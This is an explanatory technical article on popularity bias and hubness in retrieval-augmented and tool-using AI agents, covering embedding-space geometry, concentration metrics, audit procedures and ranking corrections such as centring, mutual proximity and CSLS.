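# Hubs and popularity shortcuts in retrieval-augmented and tool-using AI agents

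## What counts as a popularity shortcut

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents fetched for that question as well as what it learned in training. The documents can come from a company's files, a product catalogue or the open web. In an AI agent, the model also decides when to search, what to search for, which pages to open and which software tools to call. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, distinguish fixed pipelines, where the designer schedules the steps in advance, from agents, where the model picks them at run time.

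An agent that retrieves documents or selects tools has to choose a few items from a very large set. It should choose by relevance, meaning how well an item meets the request. But it may also choose a document, source or tool because it is popular in some sense. The item may sit near the middle of the index, concern somebody famous, or come from a well-known site. A popularity shortcut is a choice that follows popularity when a less popular option would have served the request better. Engineers can test for this, but not by counting how often a system cites big websites.

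### One question, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent which travel insurance covers a trek above 4,000 metres.

Standard RAG, as Anthropic, the AI company, describes it, starts before the question arrives by splitting the documents into chunks of no more than a few hundred tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings should have embeddings that are close together.

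Popularity can influence an agent's first search query, because the agent may add a name from its training data, such as an insurer's, that the user didn't mention. *The Popular Get More Popular* (Monaco, Lenti and Pierri, 2026) audited three AI search engines with shopping questions from the Italian market. For one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the searches were visible in order, so the audit could check whether brands in the answers had already been named in the first search, before the model had received any web pages. Among travel brands, this happened 45% of the time for the most popular fifth and 7% for the least popular fifth. In insurance, the figures were 8% and 1%.

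Next comes the embedding search. The system embeds the query too, giving a vector q, and compares it with the vector d of each chunk, usually by cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In top-k search, the system keeps the k chunks with the highest scores. Large indexes use approximate methods that find most of the nearest chunks without comparing the query with every chunk. Many systems also run a keyword search and merge the two lists. The keyword search typically uses BM25, a formula that scores exact word matches.

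A chunk titled "Travel insurance: an overview" may lie fairly close to hundreds of different queries and displace the one policy clause about altitude from the results. Facts the embedding model has learned can also create a popularity shortcut. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, built pairs of one-sentence passages that were identical except for the answer they named. In all eight retrieval models tested, the more strongly the model expected one answer over the other, the more the search favoured the passage naming it, with correlations from 0.21 to 0.52. The study measured the models' expectations rather than how well known the answers were, but the two presumably overlap a good deal.

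Then a reranker, a slower model that scores each candidate against the query, reorders the results. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), advises reranking the top hundred hits and passing six to twelve passages to the language model. In a deep research agent, which searches many times before it writes a long answer, the reranker can run directly after each search call, as in *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026), so the agent receives only the results the reranker kept. A reranker trained on examples in which well-known names tended to be right can also favour those names.

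The agent now uses titles, snippets and web addresses to choose what to open or recommend. It might instead choose a tool to call, such as an insurance comparison service. A familiar name can sway either choice.

Finally, the model writes the answer and attaches citations. Popularity can show up separately in the text and in the citations. When Monaco and colleagues checked brand mentions against the pages the engines had returned, 36.2% of the mentioned names appeared only on third-party pages. A brand can be prominent in the text while its own site gets no citation.

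Testing a later stage doesn't reveal what was lost at an earlier one. If the altitude clause wasn't in the top hundred results, neither the reranker nor the agent could have picked it, and a test of the agent alone would show nothing wrong. An auditor therefore needs a log of every stage: the queries, the retrieved passages and the model's outputs. Van Duijn and colleagues already recommend keeping these.

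### Four kinds of popularity

"Popular" has meant several things so far, and they need separate measurements.

Geometric popularity depends on a document's position in the embedding space. Its basic measure is the k-occurrence, which in a retrieval system is the number of test queries for which a document appears among the k nearest results. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) used this count in *Hubs in Space* to study hubs in high-dimensional data. A document with a very high k-occurrence is called a hub, and one that the search never or almost never returns is called an anti-hub. According to *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026), hubs can arise from the geometry of high-dimensional data alone and can appear in the results of many unrelated queries. A document can therefore be a hub even if nobody has ever visited it or linked to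 it.

Entity popularity is how often a reference corpus such as Wikipedia mentions or links to a person, place or thing. It approximates how often the name appeared in a language model's training data. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of language models' knowledge, estimates popularity from page views, links from other entries, the number of neighbours in a knowledge graph and several similar counts.

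Graph degree matters in systems that store documents as a network, with entities or passages as nodes and the relations between them as edges. A node's degree is its number of edges. Retrieval starts from the nodes that match the question and moves to their neighbours, so a node with thousands of edges is easy to reach. *Breaking the Static Graph* (2026) describes random walks that end up disproportionately on generic nodes such as "United States" or "Song", and so miss the specific entity that would have connected two facts.

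The fourth kind is the reputation or traffic of a source or tool. A source is the site or publisher an item comes from, usually counted by registered web domain. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) checked whether each domain was among the thousand or the million most visited websites. Monaco and colleagues used the number of Google searches for a brand's name. For a tool, the number of downloads or past calls would be a similar measure.

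The four overlap. "United States", for example, is both famous and highly connected. But they can also differ widely. *A Comparative Analysis of Retrievability and PageRank Measures* (Sinha, Mall and Roy, 2023) counted how often each of 6.6 million Wikipedia articles reached the top 100 in a BM25 search over millions of simulated queries. This count is similar to k-occurrence, but for keyword search. Its rank correlation with PageRank, which measures popularity by links, was 0.22, and in a collection of 1.7 million ordinary web pages it was 0.07. Agreement was better near the top of the two lists, where a score that gives extra weight to the first ranks was 0.56 and 0.52 out of 1 for the two collections. So the pages that a search returns most often are somewhat likely to be the best-linked ones, but below the top the two measures are only weakly related.

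The distinction matters as much for repair as for diagnosis, because correcting an index for hubs won't stop an agent from preferring a familiar domain name.

### When popularity is good evidence

Popularity often carries information. PageRank, the link-counting method behind Google's original search engine, treats a link to a page as a vote for it. A vote from an important page counts for more, and each page splits its vote among all the pages it links to. Kirsten and colleagues note that ordinary search engines still rank results mainly by relevance and source authority. The same reasoning applies to the trekker's insurer. A customer cannot inspect the firm's finances, but Monaco and colleagues, who go on to criticise the engines, concede that an established brand often goes with better quality control and more satisfied customers. An obscure page may never have had a reader who would notice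 a mistake in it.

Hubs can be harmless. Glossaries and overviews properly match many queries because they are general, and *When Global Gating Is Enough* (2026) warns that a filter against malicious hubs must let them through. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, found useful hubs in language models' next-word predictions, where the hubs were common tokens like "the" and the comma. On one text collection, the model Pythia was right 39% of the time when its top prediction was a hub and 28% when it was not. The graph-based retrieval system *LiteRAG* (2026) allows for harmless hubs in its scoring by penalising high-degree nodes less when they belong to the same topical region as the node the search came from.

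Popularity is a sensible stand-in for quality when the agent has little else to go on. It becomes a shortcut when better information is available and the agent still chooses by popularity. For example, an index might contain a small insurer's policy that covers treks up to 6,000 metres and a famous insurer's policy that covers them only up to 3,000, and the agent recommends the famous one.

Training can produce this kind of shortcut. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, trained three language models to choose between pairs of products labelled with invented shop names, and gave one shop the better product in 80% of the pairs. When the models then chose between two equally good products, they took the favoured shop's product 70% to 75% of the time, up from about half before training. The name had been useful evidence during training, and the models kept relying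 on it when it no longer indicated which product was better.

### Measuring concentration

Two standard formulas describe how unequally a system spreads its attention. Both work on retrievals, citations or tool calls. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when all items have equal shares, to nearly 1, when one item has everything. For N items with counts x₁ to x_N, sorted from smallest to largest:

G = Σ (2i − N − 1) xᵢ / (N Σ xᵢ)

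The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, or HHI, is the sum of squared shares, where sᵢ is the fraction that goes to source i:

HHI = Σ sᵢ²

Its reciprocal, 1/HHI, is the effective number of equally sized sources.

If an answer's ten citations are split 7, 1, 1, 1 among four sources, the HHI is 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52, and 1/0.52 is about 1.9. The answer cites four sources but is about as concentrated as one that cites two equally. The Gini coefficient of the same split is 18/40, or 0.45.

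Suppose the system had also retrieved six other sources and cited none of them. Counting those six as zeros raises the Gini coefficient to 0.78, while the HHI stays at 0.52. Anyone who reports a Gini coefficient therefore has to say which items they counted, and coefficients calculated from different lists of items can't be compared.

Neither formula measures popularity. The source with seven citations could be a mountaineering club's website with forty readers a month. Ten citations to ten different household names give an HHI of 0.10, the lowest possible for ten citations. Three findings each need their own evidence: that citations concentrate on few sources, that those sources are popular, and that their popularity displaced something more relevant. Only the third finding establishes a popularity shortcut.

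### The test

A matched comparison, or an intervention that changes only popularity, can reveal a popularity shortcut. Concentration alone does not prove one, because questions and good evidence are also concentrated. If seven in ten users ask about the same country's tax rules, seven in ten of a good system's citations will go to that country's tax authority.

A matched comparison sets side by side options that meet the request equally well but differ in popularity or source. A model may select one shop more often because its products are better or appear higher in the list. To control for this, Song and colleagues paired search results that satisfied the same requirements, according to a judging model that could not see the source. They also showed each list in every rotation so that each item appeared once in each position. The paired items still differ in wording and detail, which could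 affect the choice. An intervention rules this out by swapping the source names while keeping the text the same, then checking whether the choice changes. The experiment by Song and colleagues tests the effect of a source's identity, not its popularity, and half the models avoided Expedia even though it is well known.

A test of popularity itself has to swap a better-known name for a lesser-known one, as Monaco and colleagues did. To test the ranking step, they gave four models five product pages to rank and changed only the names on one page. That page ranked 0.44 positions higher under its real brand and product name than under invented ones. A better-known real brand ranked only 0.05 positions higher than a lesser-known one, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Their audit had found that brands in the most popular fifth got 1.4 to 2.8 times as many mentions and citations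 as the average brand, depending on the engine, but the experiment shows that such observational numbers can't settle whether popularity itself is the cause.

Despite this null result for ranking, the engines may still use popularity shortcuts at other stages. The ranking experiment ran with web search off and started with five pages already supplied, so it could not detect a famous name that entered earlier, through the search query.

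In any such test, an invented or unknown name is a fair reason to doubt a page that nobody can check, so the tester should use requests whose correct answer is settled by facts on the page. A preference between equally good options shows that popularity affects the choice, but not that the user lost anything. If two insurers cover the trek equally well and the agent always names the famous one, only the smaller firm is worse off. To show that popularity displaced a better option, the tester has to make the less popular option better and see whether the agent still passes it over.

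The audit starts at the index and works towards the finished answer:

1. Count k-occurrences in the index to find natural hubs, and correct the ranking where they crowd out relevant documents.
2. Look for hubs that an attacker planted.
3. Test retrieval for bias toward well-known entities and highly connected graph nodes.
4. Measure how concentrated the citations are, and separately how popular the cited sources are.
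5. Swap source names, then tool names, to see whether the agent's choices follow them.
6. Check whether popular sources make answers wrong.
7. Trace each claim back to where its source got it.

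## Measuring hubs in an embedding index

The audit starts by counting k-occurrences. The count for a document d, written N_k(d), is the number of test queries that have d among their top k results. Radovanović and colleagues used the other points in a data set in place of test queries. The counts always add up to k times the number of queries, so each extra appearance of a hub takes a slot from another document.

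They summarise the whole set of counts by its skewness:

S = E[(N_k − μ)³] / σ³

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the counts. Cubing gives the extreme counts most of the weight. A symmetrical distribution has a skewness of 0, and one in which a few documents have very high counts has a large positive skewness. In a test on 10,000 random points with independent, normally distributed coordinates and k = 5, skewness rose with dimension, from 0.12 in 3 dimensions to 2.06 in 20 and 19.2 in 100.

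### Why hubs form

Text embeddings commonly have 768 to about 3,000 dimensions. With that many dimensions, distances between points concentrate, meaning they become nearly equal. When Nielsen and colleagues plotted 10,000 distances between random points in 300 dimensions, most were around 25 and none was below 20.

When all distances are nearly equal, being slightly closer to the other points matters a lot. Among 10,000 random points of the same kind in 768 dimensions, the typical distance from the mean of the data is 27.7, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026), in *GICDM*, use Pythagoras' theorem to relate these distances to the distances between points. Seen from the mean, two random points are nearly at right angles, so the squared distance between them is about the sum of their squared distances from the mean. A typical point is therefore about 39.2 from the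 others, while a point two standard deviations closer to the mean is about 38.2 from them.

A gap of 1.0 matters here because the distances from any one point have a standard deviation of only 0.9, and even the nearest of the 10,000 points is about 36 away. The more central point therefore appears in far more top-k lists. In three dimensions, a central point is also closer to other points on average, but each point's nearest neighbours are so close to it that this average difference hardly affects the top-k lists.

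Radovanović and colleagues proved that for normally distributed data, this gap grows with dimension once the dimension is large enough. In their simulation, the correlation between a point's count and its distance from the mean was −0.05 in 3 dimensions and −0.88 in 20. Deleting the hubs wouldn't help, because the next most central points would become hubs.

Real data are less extreme because their coordinates are correlated. Their intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the data vary, can be far below their nominal dimension, the number of coordinates. Across 50 real data sets, Radovanović and colleagues found that skewness had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the nominal dimension and 0.80 with the intrinsic one. One set of handwritten digits had 216 coordinates but an intrinsic dimension of about 8, and its skewness was 0.83. When they shuffled the values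 within each coordinate, which preserved each coordinate's distribution but destroyed the correlations between coordinates, the skewness rose to 5.49.

Real data also form clusters, and hubs tend to sit near the centre of their own cluster rather than the centre of the whole dataset. A general page on travel insurance might therefore displace other insurance pages in the results but never appear for a question about tax.

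### Density gradients

*The Hubness Phenomenon: Fact or Artifact?* (Low and colleagues, 2013) argues that the underlying cause of hubs is a density gradient, a change from sparse to crowded regions, rather than high dimension as such. *Flattening the Density Gradient for Eliminating Spatial Centrality to Reduce Hubness* (Hara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the idea by drawing an arrow from each point to its nearest neighbour. Most arrows run towards the crowded region because it contains more potential neighbours. Points there receive many arrows and become hubs.

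Dimension still matters because it limits how many points can share the same nearest neighbour. On a line, a point can be the nearest neighbour of at most two others. In higher dimensions, the limit is the number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size, which grows exponentially with dimension. Edges also create gradients, because the neighbours of a point near the edge of a cube can only lie further in, and in high dimensions almost every point is near an edge.

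Points spread evenly over a sphere can test whether high dimension alone causes hubs, because they have no edge and no crowded middle. If it does, these points should have hubs, whereas Low and colleagues' account predicts none. Salvy and colleagues simulated 20,000 such points in 32 dimensions and the hubs disappeared, while normally distributed data in the same dimension had many. This result is also consistent with Radovanović and colleagues' explanation, which requires some points to be more central than others, since no point is more central on an evenly covered sphere. In 2010 they had already noticed that normally distributed data showed no hubs under cosine similarity, which ignores vector length and so in effect places every point on a sphere.

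For normally distributed data, the two accounts are hard to separate because the centre is also the most crowded place. Hara and colleagues took the squared distance between each pair of points and subtracted both points' squared distances from the centre. This reduced the skewness from 2.83 to 0.38 for 1,000 points in 1,000 dimensions, and they showed that it also flattens the density. Both accounts also predict that a larger sample from the same distribution won't eliminate hubs.

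The two accounts differ more on normalised embeddings, which are what most retrieval systems compare. If distance from the centre were the whole problem, giving every vector the same length would solve it. The density account predicts that this helps only if the vectors then cover the sphere evenly. Salvy and colleagues report that putting real embeddings on a sphere did not eliminate hubness, which favours the density account. An auditor therefore can't assume that using cosine search removes hubs.

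### Embeddings crowded into a cone

Anisotropic embeddings cover the sphere unevenly because they crowd into a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts have a high cosine similarity. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* reproduces this with independent random vectors whose coordinates are all positive or zero. Their average cosine similarity stays high however many dimensions they have. For coordinates from a Poisson distribution with mean 3, it approaches 9/12, or 0.75, as the number of dimensions grows. Centring the vectors, by subtracting the mean from each coordinate, reduces the average to zero.

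High similarity does no harm by itself, because adding the same amount to every document's score leaves the ranking unchanged. The harm comes from differences between documents. Suppose all embeddings have length 1, so that cosine similarity is just q · d, and write each query as the average query q̄ plus a remainder r:

q · d = q̄ · d + r · d

The first term, q̄ · d, is a fixed bonus that document d gets on every query. If queries pointed evenly in all directions, q̄ and the bonus would be close to zero. When queries lie in a narrow cone, q̄ is long, and documents that point in a similar direction get a larger bonus. The auditor can compute q̄ · d for each document and check how closely it correlates with the k-occurrences. A strong correlation makes the cone a likely cause of the hubs and centring a natural first repair to try.

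### Counting from queries

Much of the theory counts how often documents appear near other documents, but an audit should count how often they appear near queries. A document's average squared distance from a set of queries equals its squared distance from the mean of the queries, plus a constant. This favours documents near the average query, which may be far from the average document because embedding models may place users' short questions and the index's long passages in different regions. A passage in the middle of the documents could therefore be a hub for other documents but never be retrieved for a user's query.

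Shigeto, Shimbo and Matsumoto (2018), in *A Fast and Easy Regression Technique for k-NN Classification*, give a formula for the case in which queries and documents have the same mean. If the documents are normally distributed with standard deviation s in each of d dimensions, and the squared lengths of two documents differ by γ standard deviations, then the average squared distances from the queries to those two documents differ by

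Δ = γ s² √(2d)

The advantage of the central document grows with dimension and with the spread of the documents. Shigeto and colleagues conclude that a transformation that pulls the documents closer together, relative to the queries, should reduce hubs, while one that pulls the queries together should create more. A document-to-document count never uses a query, so it can't detect a difference in spread between queries and documents.

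Document-to-document counts are still a useful fallback for a new index with no query log. Comparing every pair is slow in a large index. *On Finding Hubs in High Dimensions with Sampling*, by Dong, Zeng and colleagues, presents a sampling method that finds hubs with less computation.

Search researchers had been counting from queries before anyone applied the word "hub" to retrieval-augmented generation. Azzopardi and Vinay introduced retrievability in 2008 as a measure of how easily a search system can reach a document:

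r(d) = Σ o_q · f(k_dq, c)

The sum runs over all queries. The weight o_q is how likely query q is, and f depends on the document's rank k_dq and a cutoff c. In the usual version, all queries have equal weight, and f is 1 if the document is in the top c results and 0 otherwise. Retrievability then equals the query-to-document k-occurrence with k = c. The general formula is useful when some queries are much more common than others, or when the first result matters more than the tenth.

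This older literature also shows that invented queries can be a poor substitute for real ones. In *Exploring the Nexus Between Retrievability and Query Generation Strategies*, Sinha, Mall and Roy (2024) computed retrievability under BM25 for collections of news articles, web pages and Wikipedia articles, using four sets of simulated queries and one set of real queries from the search logs that AOL released in 2006. Real queries gave Gini coefficients of 0.60 to 0.68, and simulated ones 0.31 to 0.64. Even with the best simulation, which built queries from noun phrases and similar patterns, the scores of individual documents had a correlation of only 0.21 to 0.31 with their scores under real queries. These results are for keyword search, but nothing suggests that embedding search is less sensitive to the choice of queries. An auditor who asks a language model to write the test queries could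 easily end up with the wrong list of hubs.

### Running the count

1. Sample real queries from the log, and decide whether to keep repeats. With repeats, the counts describe what users receive. Without them, a few very common questions can't dominate the result.
2. Run the queries through the live search with its normal settings. Record the list that goes to the reranker and the shorter list that goes to the language model.
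3. Count the appearances of every chunk in the index. Include the chunks that never appear, since a log of results will not list them.
4. Report the skewness, the Gini coefficient and the share never retrieved, along with the values that chance alone would give.
5. Read the top hubs by hand, each next to a random selection of the queries that retrieved it.

The chance values are easy to work out. With N documents, Q queries and k results per query, there are kQ slots, so at least 1 − kQ/N of the documents must go unretrieved whenever kQ is smaller than N. If each query drew its k results at random, the expected share never retrieved would be

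(1 − k/N)^Q ≈ e^(−kQ/N)

A common definition of a hub is a point whose count is more than two standard deviations above the mean, as in *Class imbalance and the curse of minority hubs* (Tomašev and Mladenić, 2013). For an audit, it is often simpler to take the fifty points with the highest counts, because extreme hubs inflate the standard deviation and raise the threshold for all other points. Repeating the count on two random halves of the queries shows whether the same chunks have the highest counts in both.

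Reading the hubs by hand shows which ones are problems. A glossary that appears for 300 queries can stay if it helps with most of them. A cookie notice, an empty template or a table of contents that appears as often is taking up result slots. An overview that keeps displacing more specific passages is the case that needs a correction.

A document may have a count of zero only because nobody asked about it. To check, the auditor can take a sample of these documents, write a question that each one answers, and see whether the search retrieves that document. In the trekking example, if a question about insurance above 4,000 metres doesn't retrieve the altitude clause, the search is missing the clause even when it's relevant.

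### A worked example on MS MARCO

In *HypRAG*, Madhu, Bui and colleagues (2026) published one of the few full sets of hubness counts for text retrieval. They built embedding models that work in hyperbolic space, a curved space whose volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre. They measured hubness on 100,000 passages from MS MARCO, Microsoft's collection of search questions and web passages, using 6,980 queries and k = 10.

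That makes 69,800 slots for 100,000 passages. Even a search that never returned the same passage twice would leave 30.2% unretrieved, and filling the slots at random would leave about 50%. The "random" row below is calculated the same way.

| Model and pooling | Skewness | Never retrieved | Passages retrieved at least once | Average appearances of those passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyTE-FH (hyperbolic), CLS pooling | 141.4 | 97.45% | 2,550 | 27.4 |
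| EucBERT (ordinary space), mean pooling | 71.3 | 74.30% | 25,700 | 2.7 |
| HyTE-FH (hyperbolic), outward pooling | 17.0 | 61.60% | 38,400 | 1.8 |
| Random filling | 1.2 | 49.8% | 50,200 | 1.4 |

Pooling turns a model's token vectors into one vector for the passage. CLS pooling uses the vector of a special summary token, and mean pooling averages all the token vectors. Madhu and colleagues propose outward pooling, a weighted average that gives more weight to tokens far from the centre.

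With CLS pooling, about 2,550 passages filled every slot. This is bad whatever the passages contain, because if each query had its own best passage, at most 2,550 of the 6,980 queries, or 37%, could have received theirs. In an index of 100,000, a skewness of 141 would result if five passages had equal, very high counts and the rest had almost none. So a handful of passages probably appeared for a large part of the queries, while the other 2,500 or so appeared far less often.

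In the best row, 61.6% of the passages never appeared, but this share alone doesn't show that the index is badly broken, since it is only about 12 percentage points above random filling. Random filling is also not the ideal, because some passages may answer none of the 6,980 questions. With so few slots, random filling would also give a high Gini coefficient, about 0.60. The skewness of 17.0, compared with 1.2 by chance, is better evidence that some hubs remain.

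More queries would make the measurement more informative. If results were picked at random, 46,000 queries would leave only 1% of the passages unretrieved, so a large share of unretrieved passages would be hard to explain by chance.

The two hyperbolic rows use the same model architecture but different pooling, so comparing them gives good evidence that pooling matters. The EucBERT row differs in both pooling and model geometry, so the drop in skewness from 71.3 to 17.0, which Madhu and colleagues credit to their pooling method, could come from either.

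Their explanation for the worst row is also incomplete. They prove that plain averaging in hyperbolic space pulls passages towards the centre, where hubs form, and they call the CLS result consistent with that proof, but CLS pooling doesn't average the tokens. The hubness table omits plain averaging in the hyperbolic model, which would test the explanation. They did test that combination for general quality, and it came last. The table also doesn't show how often a hub displaced a relevant passage.

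### From artificial data to current models

*High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* is the most systematic recent test of how hubness changes with dimension. It uses artificial datasets of 500 random points, drawn from seven kinds of distribution in 2 to 10,000 dimensions. Both the Gini coefficient and the skewness of the neighbour counts rise with dimension. The paper plots these results without giving values, but exact values would be of little use for another index, because skewness also depends on the number of points and on k.

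The direction of the effect probably carries over to trained embeddings, but its size doesn't. In the simulations the coordinates are independent, so the intrinsic dimension equals the nominal one. The coordinates of trained embeddings are correlated, and the shuffling experiment on handwritten digits suggests that this makes hubs milder than a simulation would predict. Trained embeddings can still look like the simulated data when the coordinates are examined one at a time. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) studied a popular family of sentence embedding models and found that the values in each dimension seemed close to normally distributed. Anisotropy can instead make hubs more severe. The models in *HypRAG* all have 768 dimensions, yet their skewness ranges from 17 to 141, so an engineer can't infer the hubness of an index from the number of dimensions alone.

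Published hub counts for the text embedding models companies use today are hard to find. *From Topology to Retrieval* (2025), which covers models as recent as Qwen3-Embedding, reports that retrievability differs between embedding models even on the same queries. Madhu and colleagues compared their system with several public models on answer quality, but published hub counts only for their own small research models, which have 149 million parameters each.

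They do describe one striking case with a public model, the embedding model GTE. They say it returned the same generic passages about picture quality, SmartThings and antenna connections for every question about a Samsung television manual. One question was about the guide to Bixby, Samsung's voice assistant, and the language model could only reply that the passages didn't mention it. Returning the same passages every time is hard to reconcile with GTE's score of 0.69 out of 1 for answer relevance on the same manual. When a widely used model gives every query the same results, the auditor should first suspect a setup mistake, such as the wrong pooling or a missing instruction prefix.

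Better numbers exist for images. Salvy and colleagues found hubness in embedding spaces commonly used to evaluate image and audio generators. *MINER* (2026) gives counts for a search system built on SigLIP 2, a model that embeds text and images in the same space. With 8,231 text queries, 3,248 images and 10 results per query (k = 10), each image would appear about 25 times if the results were spread evenly. The most retrieved image appeared 212 times, the skewness of the counts was 2.35, and 1.6% of the images never appeared.

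That 1.6% can't be compared directly with the 61.6% in *HypRAG*, because the two papers had different numbers of slots per item. *MINER* had 25 slots per image, so random filling would have left out practically no images, yet about 50 were still missing. *HypRAG* had only 0.7 slots per passage, so chance alone accounts for most of its zeros.

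## Correcting the ranking for natural hubs

If some of the top hubs turn out to crowd out better passages, an engineer can delete them or change how the search scores them. Deletion is right for cookie notices and empty templates. For real documents, most of the standard corrections come down to subtracting a fixed penalty from each document's similarity score:

corrected score = s(q, d) − b(d)

Here s(q, d) is the similarity between query q and document d, and b(d) estimates how similar d is to queries in general. The methods differ mainly in how they estimate b(d), and none of them retrains the embedding model. They may or may not also stop hubs that an attacker plants.

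### Subtracting the mean

Centring subtracts the mean vector μ from every embedding. Suzuki, Hara and colleagues (2013), in *Centering Similarity Measures to Reduce Hubs*, proposed it as a remedy for hubs. Multiplying out the new similarity shows why it can work:

(q − μ) · (d − μ) = q · d − μ · d − q · μ + μ · μ

The last two terms are the same for every document, so they don't affect the ranking. The second term is a penalty, b(d) = μ · d. If μ is the average query, the penalty cancels the fixed bonus that documents get when embeddings crowd into a cone.

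Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, tested two versions on 38 text embedding models. One subtracts μ and rescales each vector to length 1. The other removes only the part of each embedding e that lies along the mean's direction μ̂, and then rescales:

e′ = (e − (e · μ̂) μ̂) / ‖e − (e · μ̂) μ̂‖

The second version is less sensitive to errors in estimating the mean, and it improved retrieval more than the first for 35 of the 38 models. Compared with no correction, it clearly improved retrieval for 22 models, made no clear difference for 12 and made retrieval worse for 4. However, five models from one family accounted for about four-fifths of the total gain, and the selection of models favoured those with a long mean vector. The tests measured search quality rather than hub counts, so the gains may not come from having fewer hubs.

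Centring takes little work. Ren and colleagues estimated the mean from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences, and after that the engineer transforms the stored vectors once and rebuilds the index. Subtracting the mean from queries alone avoids the rebuild, since (q − μ) · d gives the same ranking as the formula above, but it also omits the rescaling. That step seems to matter, because average scores moved by at most 0.15 percentage points when Ren and colleagues subtracted the mean without rescaling.

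Subtracting one global mean can't fix hubs that sit at the centres of many separate clusters. Hara, Suzuki and colleagues found in *Localized centering* that centring reduces the hubness caused by high dimension but not the kind that appears in large samples. Ren and colleagues tried whitening, a stronger form of centring that also rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance, on five models, and it lowered each model's average score by 0.6 to 5.2 points.

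The length of the mean vector, which lies between 0 and 1 for embeddings of length 1, is a quick first check. A model whose mean vector had a length of 0.85 gained an average of 0.6 points across all tasks from the second version, while a model with a length of 0.19 gained nothing. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, found a similar pattern in 19 models. Removing the dominant directions helped only the models in which a few directions held most of the variance, and these did not include the fine-tuned models that companies commonly use for retrieval.

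### Local scaling and mutual proximity

Hubs create one-sided neighbour relations. A hub may be among the ten nearest neighbours of 500 documents, but at most ten of those documents can be among its own ten nearest. In *Local and Global Scaling Reduce Hubs in Space*, Schnitzer, Flexer and colleagues (2012) tested two ways to make neighbour relations more symmetrical.

Local scaling adjusts each distance for how crowded the surroundings are. In the version they tested,

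scaled distance = dist(x, y) / √(m(x) · m(y))

where m(x) is the average distance from x to its k nearest neighbours. A hub in a crowded region has a small m, so its scaled distances grow. In a search, x is the query and m(x) is the same for every document, so only the document's own m affects the ranking. Schnitzer and colleagues cite an image search in which a related method cut the top-ten appearances of the most frequent image from 1,062 to 54.

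Mutual proximity uses the whole collection instead of the nearest neighbours:

MP(x, y) = the share of items that are further from x than y is, and also further from y than x is

Suppose a query lies close to a hub, but 300 of the 1,000 documents lie closer to that hub than the query does. The mutual proximity between the query and the hub then can't exceed 0.70. For an ordinary document at the same distance from the query, with only 20 others closer to it than the query is, mutual proximity can reach 0.98.

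The exact form of both methods takes a lot of computation because it compares every pair of items, or about 500 billion pairs for a million documents. *scikit-hubness*, a software package for measuring and reducing hubness, offers approximate versions whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of items, according to Feldbauer, Rattei and Flexer (2019). Mutual proximity also has to compare each new query with at least a sample of the documents. Either method can miss the hubs that users' queries retrieve if it uses only distances between documents.

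In *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023), Nielsen and Hansen applied mutual proximity to text embeddings. They combined it with f-norm, which replaces the values in each coordinate with draws from a normal distribution while keeping their rank order, then rescales each vector to length 1. To evaluate the result, they classified each text by the topic of its nearest neighbours. For one pretrained model on a collection of newsgroup posts, skewness fell from 7.58 to 1.89 and the error rate fell from 31.8% to 28.9%.

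The gains were larger where hubness was high. On two other collections the same model started with a skewness of about 2, and its error rate fell by only 0.2 percentage points. Among the hundreds of models that Nielsen and Hansen trained themselves, the combined method reduced errors in every case where skewness started above 3.

Mutual proximity alone left some large hubs in the newsgroup collection, which were blank posts. The collection contained 268 blank posts, and ten of them had a k-occurrence above 100 both before and after the correction. Deleting blank texts is simpler than applying any of these formulas. F-norm is difficult to use in live search because queries arrive one at a time, whereas Nielsen and Hansen transformed all the test texts together with the training texts.

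### Cross-domain similarity local scaling

Cross-domain similarity local scaling, or CSLS, comes from *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017), which used it to match words between languages. It applies the idea of local scaling to two different sets of points, such as queries and documents:

CSLS(q, d) = 2 s(q, d) − r(q) − r(d)

The term r(d) is the document's average similarity to its k nearest queries, and r(q) is the query's average similarity to its k nearest documents. As *Improving Word Translation via Two-Stage Contrastive Learning* (2022) points out, r(q) is the same for every candidate, so dropping it does not change the ranking.

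Suppose the trekker's question brings up both the overview, which is a hub, and the altitude clause that answers it:

| Document | Similarity to the query | Neighbourhood average r(d) | 2 × similarity − r(d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overview (hub) | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Altitude clause | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

Ordinary search ranks the overview first, but CSLS ranks the clause first. The overview's score of 0.70 is barely above what it gets with its usual queries, while 0.66 is unusually high for the clause. CSLS ranks a hub below another document when the hub's neighbourhood average exceeds the other document's by more than twice the hub's lead in similarity. Here the averages differ by 0.18, which is more than twice the lead of 0.04.

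CSLS needs a set of queries to calculate r(d), and many published results use the test queries themselves. *MINER*, for example, calculates the correction from all the captions in the test set. A live search system can't do this because its future queries are unknown. When *Balance Act* (2023) replaced the test queries with training or validation queries in two video search tests, CSLS performed significantly worse.

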